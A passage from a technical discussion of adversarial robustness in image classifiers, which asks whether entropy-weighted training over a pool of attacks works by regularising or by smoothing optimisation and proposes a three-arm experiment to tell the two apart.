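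The evidence is mixed on whether EntropySGD acts as a regulariser or improves optimisation. Over the course of training, it lowered robust accuracy on the training images and raised it on test images, as a regulariser would. But when Kanai and colleagues compared the best checkpoints, EntropySGD had the lowest training loss, which suggests better optimisation.

Smoothing has also played a modest part in the strongest results. The best WideResNet-34-10 in the EntropySGD experiments reached 56.3% accuracy under attack. Robey and colleagues list a slightly smaller network from 2023 at 67.3% under the same attack and nearly the same budget. That network's training included weight averaging and a smooth activation, but its main advantage was a large set of extra images from a diffusion model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA as "competitive" on CIFAR-10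 and does not present it as a clear advance in robustness. Among recent results, the case for intervention is clearest in the one-step training against sparse attacks that Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied. Feng and Paudice (2026) prove a convergence theorem showing that linear classifiers can become robust without intervention.

A controlled experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing three ways of training on the same pool of attacks:

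- *Worst attack.* Each update uses only the attack with the highest loss.
- *Soft weights.* Each update averages over all the attacks, with the entropy weights derived above. These change continuously as the losses change.
- *Rank weights.* Each update averages over all the attacks, but the worst always gets one fixed weight, the second-worst another, and so on. The weights equal the average weight each rank received in the soft version.

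The last two average over equally many attacks and favour the worst ones to the same degree, so they should regularise about equally. But with rank weights, the gradient still jumps whenever two attacks swap ranks. In the two-attack example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give the loss 0.3|θ|, which still has a kink at θ = 0. The benefit comes from averaging if both versions beat training on the worst attack by the same amount, and from smoothing if only the soft weights help.

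The attacks in the pool would have to move continuously, because jumps would confound the comparison. A network with smooth activations, fixed starting points and the raw-gradient method of Yang and colleagues would ensure this continuity, provided the searches don't start near a valley. The stopping point should depend on separate validation images, and the final test should use AutoAttack.
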